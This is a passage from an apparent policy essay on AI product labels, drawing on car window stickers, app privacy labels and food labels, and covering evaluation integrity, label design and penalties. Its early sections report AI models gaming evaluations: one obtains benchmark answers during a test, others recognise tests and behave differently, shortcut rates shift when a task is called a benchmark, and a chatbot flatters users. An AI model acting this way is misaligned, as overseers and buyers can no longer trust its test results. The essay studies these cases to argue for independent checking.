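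A system with web access can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised which benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers. Anthropic disclosed this, but a buyer who saw only the score would have had no reason to suspect it.

### Reporting only the best result

An AI developer can choose the best of many versions of a model, much as Hyundai and Kia chose the best runs of a car. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site showed that a company could gain an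 advantage even by submitting identical versions.

Yang and Chen (2026) note in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that Meta tested 27 versions before releasing one of its Llama 4 models. Suppose a developer tests each of 27 versions of an assistant on 500 questions, and each version would answer 90 percent of all possible questions correctly. If luck affects each score independently, the highest score will typically be between 92 and 93 percent, even though no version is better than the others. The real effect is usually smaller because related versions tend to fail the same questions. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related versions need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are.

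They also examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on a public leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to count as evidence that the higher-ranked model was better, even without allowing for hidden versions. The third-ranked model had a clearer lead, but that lead would also lose statistical support if its developer had privately tried three or more versions.

Readers can't correct a score for the number of versions tested, because developers keep that number and the lower-scoring versions private. A labelling law could require the developer to state how many versions it tested and to report the average score across all runs of the version it sells. An inspector would need the developer's records to confirm either figure.

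### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect a test, but AI models can often recognise one without being programmed to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of AI interactions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to near the American level within months.

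Recognizing a test distorts a system's label only if the system then behaves differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at one task, but in 7 percent when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed.

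OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction. All six models it studied made worse choices in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. OpenAI has an interest in this finding, and outsiders can't easily check it because they don't have the company's records of real use.

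The EPA could correct its old mileage figures with fixed percentages because its tests generally overstated fuel economy. No such correction would work for AI if some systems behave better in tests than in real use and others behave worse. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging more test scores doesn't help either. In its example, a test finds deceptive behaviour in 5 percent of cases, below a limit of 10 percent. If the rate in real use is 20 percentage points higher, the system behaves deceptively in 25 percent of cases, which is over the limit.

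Anthropic sometimes withholds results that it doesn't trust. Its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 left out the full results of three families of extreme scenarios because the model had often said that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). Leaving them out is more honest than printing a reassuring score, and resembles the "not rated" statement on a car's window sticker.

Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43 percent of the records from one safety audit, the company found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous. An AI label would need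 to state, next to any safety result, how often this happened and which way it shifted the result.

### Abilities that a test misses

A test can also underestimate what a system can do. The test setup can cause this, as OpenAI found with ARC-AGI-3, and so can refusals. If a model declines to answer dangerous questions, its score may understate its abilities. OpenAI therefore counts such refusals as successes when it tests for dangerous abilities, which gives a cautious upper estimate. A hospital would want refusals counted as wrong answers, so a label should state how they were counted.

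The results of safeguard tests depend on how hard the testers try. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A team that had stopped after three hours might have reported that the safeguards held. When testers find no way around a system's safeguards, the label should state that and how many hours they tried, because no test can prove that no way exists.

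### Software labels that nobody checks

The closest software precedent for a self-issued AI label is the privacy label in app stores. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect, and Google introduced a similar label in 2022. Apple's early labels carried a notice that the company had not verified the information.

For *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch, Wessels and colleagues ran 1,687 iPhone apps and recorded the data the apps sent. At least 276 of them, or 16 percent, sent data that their labels did not declare. The researchers opened the apps but did not use them, so the true share was probably higher. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular Google Play apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80 percent. Google objected that a privacy policy often covers a company's other products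 too. The 16 percent figure is better evidence of false labels because it is based on the data the apps sent.

American food labels have had even higher error rates. Shen and colleagues report that 48 percent of the products the Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled in 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture later gave up on random checks. A laboratory can measure vitamins, and a researcher can record what an app sends, but most AI scores are harder to check, so unchecked AI labels would probably be wrong at least as often.

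### Ways to make AI results checkable

*Secret test sets* are already in use. ARC Prize keeps some of its games private so that developers can't train on them. But a tester usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers, which can expose them. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required customers to let it keep prompts for 30 days. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the answer key. An agency would have to write new questions regularly and publish the ones it had retired.

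Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, but with the developer's consent. After the British institute found the weakness in GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. The institute could not test the final configuration properly, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement. EPA is in a much stronger position because it can demand the car and reject the manufacturer's data.

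Independent auditors face similar limits. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR disclosed this and said that none of the other reports on its website needed such approval. Developers can also report an auditor's results themselves, as Anthropic did when it stated in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, asked Senate leaders to make independent audits mandatory.

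Compulsory audits would not be enough if developers chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied auditors who measured factory pollution. Factories usually hired their own auditors, and many of these auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors reported much more truthfully when the researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. A public body that accredited AI auditors should do the same.

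*Published logs* let outsiders recheck a result without paying to run the test again. Yang and Chen could examine those 394 rankings only because records of each model's answers to each question were public. But a log reveals the questions, so a developer or agency should publish it in full only after retiring the test. The company under examination also supplies the log and could leave out unfavourable runs.

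A *safe harbour* would protect researchers who test a system without the developer's approval. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules. Companies do invite some outside testing, such as when OpenAI offered rewards to people who could get around its biology safeguards, but in such programmes the company chooses what is tested. The rules of a safe harbour would have to exclude people who merely claim to be researchers, and researchers would still need the computing budget and the details of the original test.

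The car cases support combining two of these remedies. EPA could uncover the errors at Hyundai and Kia because it had a laboratory and legal powers. Independent researchers caught Volkswagen because they tested the cars in a way the company had not prepared for. An AI label would need both a public body that could demand the exact version of a system and run unseen questions on it, and legal protection for outsiders who test systems in other ways.

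### Whether an AI label could begin without checks

Supporters of an early AI label could argue that car labels also began unverified. The 1958 Act did not set up routine inspections, but the sticker was still useful. Waiting for a complete system of AI audits could leave buyers without any label for years.

This argument works for declared entries. A dealer or competitor could spot a false suggested price, and a false version number or release date for an AI system could be spotted too. But measured entries on the car sticker never depended on the manufacturer's word alone. EPA's laboratory in Ann Arbor opened in 1971, four years before Congress required the fuel-economy label, and NHTSA has always been responsible for the crash tests behind the star ratings.

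An AI label could therefore start with declared entries. If lawmakers want test results on the label before anyone can check them, each result should carry a notice such as "measured by the developer, not independently confirmed". The law should also set a date by which a public body must begin confirming a share of the results, because otherwise the notice could become permanent.

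## Presenting the label so that buyers and machines can use it

Even a confirmed result is of little use to someone who can't find it or misreads it. Congress designed the car sticker for a buyer on a dealer's lot, but an AI label would have a wider range of readers.

Someone choosing a chatbot may look at the label for less than a minute, probably on a phone. They can use plain facts, such as the minimum age and whether the company keeps conversations, and perhaps a few counts of failures. A purchasing officer for a hospital or school district has more time and may copy entries into a contract, so the label also needs the test date and conditions. A developer picking a model to build on will probably run their own tests. To draw up a shortlist, they mainly need the exact version, the cost per task and the available tools. Software can compare thousands of labels only if every company uses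 the same fields and units.

### Why miles per gallon misleads

Even an accurate and familiar number can mislead. Drivers pay for gallons, but miles per gallon measures how far a car goes on one gallon. To find out how much fuel a car uses over 10,000 miles, they have to divide 10,000 by its miles per gallon.

| Old car and its replacement | Gain in miles per gallon | Gallons per 10,000 miles, before and after | Gallons saved |
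|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 14 mpg | 2 | 833 to 714 | 119 |
| 28 to 40 mpg | 12 | 357 to 250 | 107 |
| 34 to 50 mpg | 16 | 294 to 200 | 94 |

A smaller gain in miles per gallon can save more fuel than a larger one. In 2008, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University gave the name "MPG illusion" to the mistake of judging fuel savings by the gain in miles per gallon. They asked 77 college students to rank five vehicle replacements by how much gas each would save. Sixty percent ranked them by the gain in miles per gallon, and 1 percent got the order right.

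In another of their experiments, 171 adults chose how a town should upgrade its cars to save the most gas. The town could replace 100 cars that got 15 miles per gallon with ones that got 19, or 100 that got 34 with ones that got 44. The first option saves about twice as much fuel. When participants saw miles per gallon alone, 25 percent chose it, but 64 percent did when they also saw gallons per 100 miles. This is good evidence that the unit affects whether people understand a label, but weaker evidence about purchases, because participants were told to minimise fuel use, while real buyers also care about price, size and looks.

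An AI label could create the same illusion by reporting tasks per dollar. Suppose one system improves from 1 task per dollar to 2, and another from 5 to 10. The second gain looks larger, but over 1,000 tasks the first saves $500 and the second $100. The label should therefore give the cost of 1,000 tasks.

### Why the fuel-economy label has no letter grade

EPA and NHTSA redesigned the fuel-economy label in 2010 and 2011. They held 32 focus groups in four cities, consulted a panel of marketing experts and ran an online survey. Focus group participants mostly preferred the familiar miles per gallon. The experts advised the agencies to combine the ratings into one score, because buyers look at a label only briefly.

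In August 2010 the agencies asked for comments on two designs. One had a large letter grade, from A+ to D, based on fuel economy and greenhouse-gas emissions. The other kept miles per gallon as the most prominent figure. Environmental groups favoured the grade, but carmakers complained that it would remind people of passing and failing at school.

The agencies dropped the letter grade in May 2011, largely because they worried that buyers would take it as a rating of the whole car. An electric car with poor crash protection could have earned an A+. Industry pressure may also have influenced the decision, but their concern was reasonable.

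The new label became compulsory with 2013 models. It includes gallons per 100 miles, the better unit, but displays it less prominently than the misleading miles per gallon, as Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency* points out. It also estimates yearly fuel cost and compares five years of fuel spending with that of an average new car.

The rules in eCFR also let manufacturers put the fuel-economy label on the same sheet as the price sticker, but only in a separate section. An AI label needs a similar boundary between the official entries and anything the seller adds, so that a company can't print its best marketing figure among the required results.

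### What readers do with AI labels and cards

The best evidence that a short document can help comes from *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025). The researchers designed a one-page summary of an AI system's data, accuracy, benefits and risks with 12 people in focus groups, then tested it on 235 others. The test used two systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car-park camera that reads licence plates. Each participant read the card for one and a longer report for the other. After each document, they wrote an email supporting or opposing the system.

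Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Readers | Email score, report | Email score, card | Average time, report | Average time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

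All three groups scored higher and took less time with the card. But writers earned high scores by making specific arguments about risks, benefits and data, which the card set out in labelled sections. The scoring didn't test whether their decisions were sensible. Some participants found that the card had too little detail for a complex choice.

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested people's decisions on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, participants could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Showing each system's accuracy helped people avoid the bad ones, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems. The benefit shrank when bad systems dominated the market.

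Another group also saw a score for the quality of each system's data, which indicated how well the system would handle new cases. These participants avoided the bad systems, but they handed only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, so they earned about 20 percent less than they would have by delegating everything. The result shows that people can understand which system is good and still not use it for many decisions. It doesn't prove that the extra information did harm, because Erlei and colleagues tested this fuller disclosure only in the market with the most bad systems.

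Interviews give a better idea of what people misread. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about labels for two image-recognition models. The labels resembled the European Union's energy labels for appliances, with an overall colour-coded grade and separate ratings for accuracy, speed, energy use and robustness. One interviewee said it was like looking for a washing machine in a store.

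Many interviewees liked the labels' simplicity but often misunderstood the details. One thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely made things up, but it referred to how well the model handled deliberately altered images. Several couldn't tell how the separate ratings produced the overall grade. Interviewees also disagreed about whether the labels were meant for developers, managers or customers. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each mistake is, but they show that a term can confuse even people who work in the field. "Wrong answers when the question contains a spelling mistake" would be clearer than "robustness".

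The interviewees also talked more about energy use after seeing it on the labels. Fischer and colleagues see this as a useful nudge towards sustainability. This effect also means that whoever chooses the label's entries influences what buyers care about.

### How a safety grade could create unwarranted trust

A label can make people trust an AI system more without telling them whether it works. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland about imagined uses of AI. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100, learned about an existing certification label for digital services, then rated the same uses again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

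After people saw the label, their average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis and hiring, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses, such as recommending music. Some of the increase may have come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to find. This can't be ruled out because no comparison group gave a second rating without the label.

The label's 35 criteria covered security, data protection, reliability of service and fair treatment of users, but not whether the AI gave correct answers. So people were more willing to trust a medical diagnosis partly because the company encrypted its data. In separate interviews, some of the 12 participants warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 said "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected.

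A label's effect on trust may depend on who issues it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change trust in an AI system, but raised it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. A government grade could therefore be especially persuasive to people who trust the government, even if the tests behind it were narrow. If the product then disappoints, the grade may increase the loss of trust. The AI vendor OwnYourAI, summarising another study, reports that unreliable performance damaged trust more when a system was certified.

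An average can also hide the result that matters most to a particular buyer. Suppose an agency runs three safety tests, each scored out of 100, and gives a B for an average between 80 and 89. One chatbot scores 98 for refusing dangerous requests, 98 for medical safety and 62 for responding safely to someone considering self-harm. Another scores 86 on all three. Both average 86 and get a B, but the first fails 38 of 100 conversations about self-harm and the second fails 14. A parent who saw only the grade would have no reason to prefer the second.

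Printing a warning beside the grade would probably not solve this. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less.

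But the warnings did not reliably change how right people felt about the conflict or how willing they were to make amends. The results are consistent with a small benefit, though not a large one. A drop in reported trust is therefore poor evidence that a label protects anyone. Even with a label, developers would still have to fix a chatbot that flatters its users.

### Comparing the formats

Suppose an assistant gives 31 wrong answers to 1,000 medical questions. A label could present that result in several ways, shown here with invented figures for competing assistants.

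| Format | What the reader sees | Most useful to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single grade | "Safety: B" | Someone in a hurry | Hides the weights and the worst result |
| A few rated rows | "Medical answers: 4 out of 5" | Someone comparing two chatbots | Ratings bunch at the top as systems improve |
| Plain numbers with ranges | "31 wrong in 1,000 (likely range 20 to 42). Other assistants: 12 to 95" | Purchasing officers and careful buyers | Takes longer to read |
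| Machine-readable file | Separate fields for the result, test, setup and version | Developers and comparison software | Most people can't use it directly |

Plain numbers are the best choice for the visible label. Bogucka and colleagues cite research showing that people who struggle with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". The comparison with other assistants serves the same purpose as the range of comparable cars on the fuel-economy label. The margin of error is harder to explain, but a web page could let buyers select two assistants and show whether the gap between them is too small to be meaningful.

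An overall grade is not worth its risks, even though it is the quickest format to read. Some of the people Fischer and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of setting the grade's weights themselves. That would suit an experienced developer, but most buyers would probably keep the default weights, and companies would lobby over the defaults. Letting buyers choose which rows appear first would be safer, because the results would stay the same for everyone.

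### A label that software can read

If the label were also published as a file of named fields, the web page, comparison sites and a hospital's purchasing software could all use the same results. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international standard for AI "nutrition labels". Every label would report the system's purpose, performance, limits, bias, energy use and the origin of its training data in a fixed structure. Regulators in different countries could then apply their own rules to the same file.

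The proposal's short example describes an imaginary tool that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. The example gives a fairness score of 0.92 without identifying the test used, and it gives no accuracy figure. One limitation reads "not validated for pediatric patients". A nurse would understand that, but software searching for "children" could miss it. The proposal also includes a fuller version, but the short one shows that software may be able to read a label and still be unable to compare it with others.

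Each result would need fields for the test's name and version, the setup, the number of questions, the date and who measured it. Software could then block comparisons between results with different setups, such as ARC-AGI-3 scores with and without the adapter. A missing test should have its own code, because some programs treat an empty field as zero and others skip it.

Wasi and colleagues would have developers sign the file digitally. A signature can show that nobody has altered the numbers since then, but a developer can still sign a false number. Wasi and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to rerun the tests on the same data, so the label's reliability would still depend on the auditors.

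Companies might adopt such a file before any law requires it. Wasi and colleagues point to the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, which spread after the U.S. government began asking its suppliers for one. A few large hospital networks or school systems could do the same for AI labels by rejecting bids that don't include one.

### Where to put the label when there is no window

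The 1958 Act put the sticker where a buyer would almost certainly see it. Federal rules still require the fuel-economy label to be visible from outside the car until delivery. But someone buying a new car online sees only what the seller's website shows, and Seyfarth's *"Monroney Stickers" And Protecting Car Buyers From Fraud* (2019) warns that online buyers may not see the sticker until the car arrives.

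The law firm cites a 2018 report from the online retailer Carvana that 20 percent of car buyers completed the whole purchase on a mobile device. Carvana mainly sold used cars, which don't need the sticker, so the figure is weak evidence about new-car buyers. The main advantage of a sticker on the window is that buyers can count on seeing it before they agree to a price. Online buyers still lack that assurance because dealers choose whether to post a copy, though many do.

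An AI labelling law should specify when and where customers see the label. One participant in Bogucka and colleagues' focus groups suggested printing the study's card on a smart speaker's box and, for an online service, showing it just before the user finishes registering. A chatbot's label should also appear wherever customers choose between models, and remain one tap away afterwards. If a company builds its product on another developer's model, the product's label should come first and link to the developer's label.

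A programming interface is harder to label because software may send it millions of requests without anyone opening a web page. The developer could put the label on the documentation and pricing pages and send a label number with every answer. Many interfaces already return a model name, but Chauvin and colleagues found that the system behind a name can change.

Suppose a school's software accepts the label number that its essay-grading assistant sends in May. If the assistant sends a different number on July 20, the software could hold new essays for a teacher until someone has read the new label. This works only if the developer changes the number whenever it must issue a new label, so the law should treat a wrong number as a false entry.

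## Enforcing the label

A false entry on a new car's label is a federal crime that can cost the manufacturer up to $1,000 per car. Section 4 of the 1958 Act makes each car a separate offence and sets different conditions for manufacturers and for people who tamper with the label.

| Offence | Who can commit it | Must it be wilful? | Maximum penalty per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not attaching a label | Manufacturer | Yes | $1,000 |
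| Failing to make the required entries clearly and legibly | Manufacturer | Yes | $1,000 |
| Making a false entry | Manufacturer | The text doesn't require it | $1,000 |
| Removing, altering or defacing the label before the buyer takes the car | Anyone | Yes | $1,000, a year in prison, or both |

Congress put "willfully" (roughly, on purpose and knowing the act is wrong) before the failure to make clear entries but did not repeat it before "makes a false endorsement" in the same sentence. Read literally, the Act makes a carmaker guilty even if the wrong price was a typing error. A court might read it differently, because judges often presume that a crime requires a guilty state of mind.

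Only tampering with the sticker can lead to prison. That made sense in 1958, when dealers gained from hiding the suggested price and manufacturers had little reason to misstate it. An AI labeling law would need to punish false statements more severely than tampering, because a developer has a strong motive to exaggerate its own test results and controls the page on which they appear.

The $1,000 maximum, worth about $11,000 in today's money, is still in the Act, but a general federal law on criminal fines now overrides it. The Justice Department's *Monograph, Consumer Protection Branch*, an undated guide for federal prosecutors, lists maximum fines for wilfully removing a label of $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organisation. It gives no new figure for a manufacturer's false entry. Under the general law, a crime with no prison term is an infraction, and the maximum fine for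 a company is normally $10,000. If a maker put false labels on 100,000 cars, it could be fined up to $100 million under the Act alone, and apparently up to $1 billion under the general law.

### Who has enforced the 1958 Act

NHTSA is responsible for the safety ratings on the sticker, but the Justice Department generally enforces the Act, as NHTSA explained in a letter. The Justice Department most often enforces it by sending warning letters to dealers. Buyers cannot sue under the Act, so when they complain, the department tells them about other ways to seek redress.

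Prosecutors took some early cases to court. Melvin Cummings, a Pittsburgh dealer, was charged on eight counts with removing the labels from eight cars in May 1959, seven months after the Act took effect. He argued that Congress had no power over local sales. In *United States v. Cummings* (1960), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania reasoned that buyers who could not work out the price bought fewer cars, which reduced demand for steel and so affected trade between states. A year later, another judge of that court, hearing a case with five counts of label removal, noted that *Cummings* had upheld the Act (*United States v. Binkley*, 1961).

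In a 1960 appeal published by Leagle, a company and its president challenged their convictions for removing parts of three labels. The missing parts listed the cars' identification numbers and the dealer that had received them. Monroney had wanted the dealer's name on the label to expose bootlegging. In *Boise Dodge, Inc. v. United States* (1969), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Idaho dealer's conviction, based on circumstantial evidence, for removing labels from two new Dodges.

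All four decisions concerned removal of the sticker rather than a manufacturer's false entry on it, the offence that would matter most for AI. Four decisions can't show how often prosecutors used the Act.

The requirement of wilfulness also excuses much carelessness. In *Don't Get Stuck With Window Stickers* (F&I and Showroom, 2007), a firm that checks dealers' compliance described finding new-car stickers in glove boxes and on the floor. Some dealers had taken them off to tint the windows, and nobody had put them back. By contrast, *49 USC 32309*, which sets the penalty for violating the 1992 law on the origin of parts, requires wilfulness only for manufacturers. A dealer who merely fails to keep the parts-origin label on the car owes a civil penalty of up to $1,000, which the government can collect without a criminal conviction.

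Inspections of used cars suggest how often sellers neglect a label when they must post it themselves. The FTC (2018) and 12 partner agencies checked more than 2,300 cars at 94 dealerships for the Buyers Guide, a separate window sticker about warranties. They found it on 70 percent of the cars, and almost half of those cars had the version that became mandatory earlier that year.

The Justice Department's Consumer Protection Branch, which enforced the 1958 Act, no longer exists. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Launches New “Enforcement & Affirmative Litigation Branch,” Replacing Consumer Protection Branch* (2025) reports that the department planned to disband it by September 30, 2025, and announced its replacement days before that date. The new branch presumably inherited the Act but is unlikely to prioritize a law enforced mostly by warning letters.

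The same office pursued odometer fraud much harder. Winding back a used car's odometer can raise its price by thousands of dollars, and the Justice Department cites an NHTSA estimate that buyers lose more than $1 billion a year. Prison terms of 18 months to three years are common in the department's cases. State attorneys general can also sue, and the monograph says victims can recover three times their losses or $1,500, whichever is greater. An odometer reading and a suggested price are both simple facts about a car. The difference in enforcement comes mainly from the money at stake and the number of people who can sue.

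### Why counting by item doesn't work for AI

The 1958 Act counts each car as a separate violation, so the maximum fine grows with the number of buyers affected. An AI developer may publish one label for a system with 100 million users, and the maximum fine would depend almost entirely on what counts as one violation. The table applies the Act's $1,000 maximum per violation to a label that stays false for 90 days. The AI figures are invented.

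| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Each car, for comparison | 100,000 | $100 million |
| Each AI model | 1 | $1,000 |
| Each day the label is false | 90 | $90,000 |
| Each business customer | 10,000 | $10 million |
| Each user | 100 million | $100 billion |

A single $1,000 fine would not trouble any large developer, and no court would impose $100 billion in fines for one wrong number. Counting each car as a separate violation works because each is a single, expensive sale. A $1,000 fine is 2.5 percent of the price of a $40,000 car but more than four times the annual price of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription, and many chatbot users pay nothing.

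Even for cars, actual penalties can be far lower than $1,000 per vehicle. Hyundai and Kia paid a $100 million civil penalty in their emissions case, under a different law, or about $85 for each of the 1.18 million vehicles.

A share of the product's revenue is a better base for the penalty. For an assistant that earns $2 billion a year, a penalty of 3 percent of 90 days' revenue would be about $15 million. A tutoring company with revenue of $400,000 a year would owe about $3,000 for the same offence.

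The percentage also has to reflect the chance of being caught. For a penalty to remove the profit from cheating, it must be at least:

profit from the false entry ÷ probability of detection

If an inflated score brings in $10 million of extra profit and regulators catch one such case in five, the penalty must be at least $50 million to deter cheating, and a $15 million penalty would leave it profitable. The general law on criminal fines lets a court fine an offender up to twice the gain, which is enough only if regulators catch at least half of cases. Penalties could be lower if better checking caught more cases.

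### Penalties in AI disclosure laws

| Law or bill | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8094 (bill) | FTC | The FTC Act's penalty for breaking a rule, $53,088 per violation in 2025 |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
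| California AB 2013 | None named | $2,500 per violation, under the state's general law on unfair competition |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The House bill, H.R. 8094, sets no penalty figure because it treats violations as breaches of an FTC trade rule. Under the FTC Act, a company owes a civil penalty for such a breach only if it knew, or plainly should have known, that the rule prohibited what it did. Each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation, so a label left false for 90 days could cost a company about $4.8 million. If the FTC could instead count a violation for each of 100 million users, the maximum would be $5.3 trillion.

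Courts have accepted very large counts of violations and then imposed much smaller penalties than those counts would allow. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that Reader's Digest had violated an FTC order nearly 18 million times, once for each letter it had mailed in breach of the order. The penalty was $1.75 million, or about ten cents a letter. This flexibility avoids absurd results, but neither a developer nor its customers could predict the penalty for a false AI label, so the bill should define what counts as one violation.

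The FTC would also have to give a company at least 14 days' notice that the law covers it before taking action. This would help a business that didn't know it had passed one of the bill's thresholds. Small and new businesses would get a three-month grace period. Neither provision gives a company a set period to correct a false entry without penalty, though such a period might be more useful for honest mistakes.

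California's SB 53 sets larger penalties but applies them more narrowly. Every frontier developer must publish the seven basic items, but only large developers can be penalized. The law's ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with the developer's own safety framework, and it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban would not cover a false claim about which languages a model supports.

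In an early complaint under SB 53's framework duty, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that the company wrote and can interpret for itself.

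AB 2013 is the weakest of these laws. Shen and colleagues expect the state attorney general to enforce it, at considerable cost. A private plaintiff would have to show that the missing disclosure caused a financial loss, and could win only an order to comply or the return of money. A novelist whose books a developer used would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

The EU's percentage-based fine avoids the counting problem and grows with the company. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for an intentional or negligent breach, but it gained that power only in August 2026. But a fine based on the whole company's revenue can be out of proportion to the product. A company with $400 billion in revenue could be fined up to $12 billion over a minor chatbot, so a penalty based on the labelled product's revenue would be fairer.

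A good AI law would also separate correction from punishment. A developer whose label has a false entry should have to correct it at once and refund customers who lost money, whatever caused the error. Fines should require at least negligence, because a careful developer can still publish a result that a later test fails to reproduce.

### How food labels came to depend on private checking

An agency with the legal power to penalize violations may still do little to enforce the rules. Shen and colleagues describe how the United States left the accuracy of food labels largely to the companies that print them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture share responsibility for labels but differ in how they review them and define some claims, while the Federal Trade Commission polices advertising. The agencies face hundreds of thousands of claims, yet from 1998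 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

Federal law gives consumers no right to sue over a food label. Some consumer groups sue under state laws instead, but these cases are expensive and have had little effect on labels overall.

Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising. Shen and colleagues say that POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, successfully sued Coca-Cola over a drink labelled "Pomegranate Blueberry". The drink contained 0.3 percent pomegranate juice. But POM won only the right to sue, which the Supreme Court granted in 2014 even though Coca-Cola said its label complied with FDA rules. A jury found for Coca-Cola in 2016. POM was also not a neutral defender of accurate claims, since the FTC had pursued it for claiming that its juice prevented disease.

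AI developers would be better placed than food companies to check their rivals' labels. A large developer already has the staff and computing power to rerun a competitor's test, and it loses customers if the competitor's score is false. But developers with similar weaknesses in their own results may prefer not to challenge each other. Large developers also have no reason to check a small tutoring product that doesn't compete with theirs.

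Shen and colleagues recommend that a disclosure law name one main enforcer, give it enough money, and set penalties in proportion to the violation. The 1958 Act names no agency, provides no money for inspections, and sets the same maximum penalty for a trivial error as for a price that is wrong by thousands of dollars. An AI law could require developers to pay a fee with each label to fund inspections. Otherwise inspections would compete with the agency's other work for staff, and the agency could spend its time on late paperwork while more harmful deception continued.

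### What the government can make a company say

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution limits compulsory labels because it protects companies from having to express views as well as from censorship. The dealer in *Cummings* challenged Congress's power over trade, so the court did not address this limit. The main precedent is *Zauderer* (1985), about a lawyer's advertisements. The Supreme Court allowed the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service, provided the rule has a reasonable purpose and is not unduly burdensome. For other required disclosures, the government usually has to prove that the requirement directly serves an important interest and restricts speech no more than necessary.

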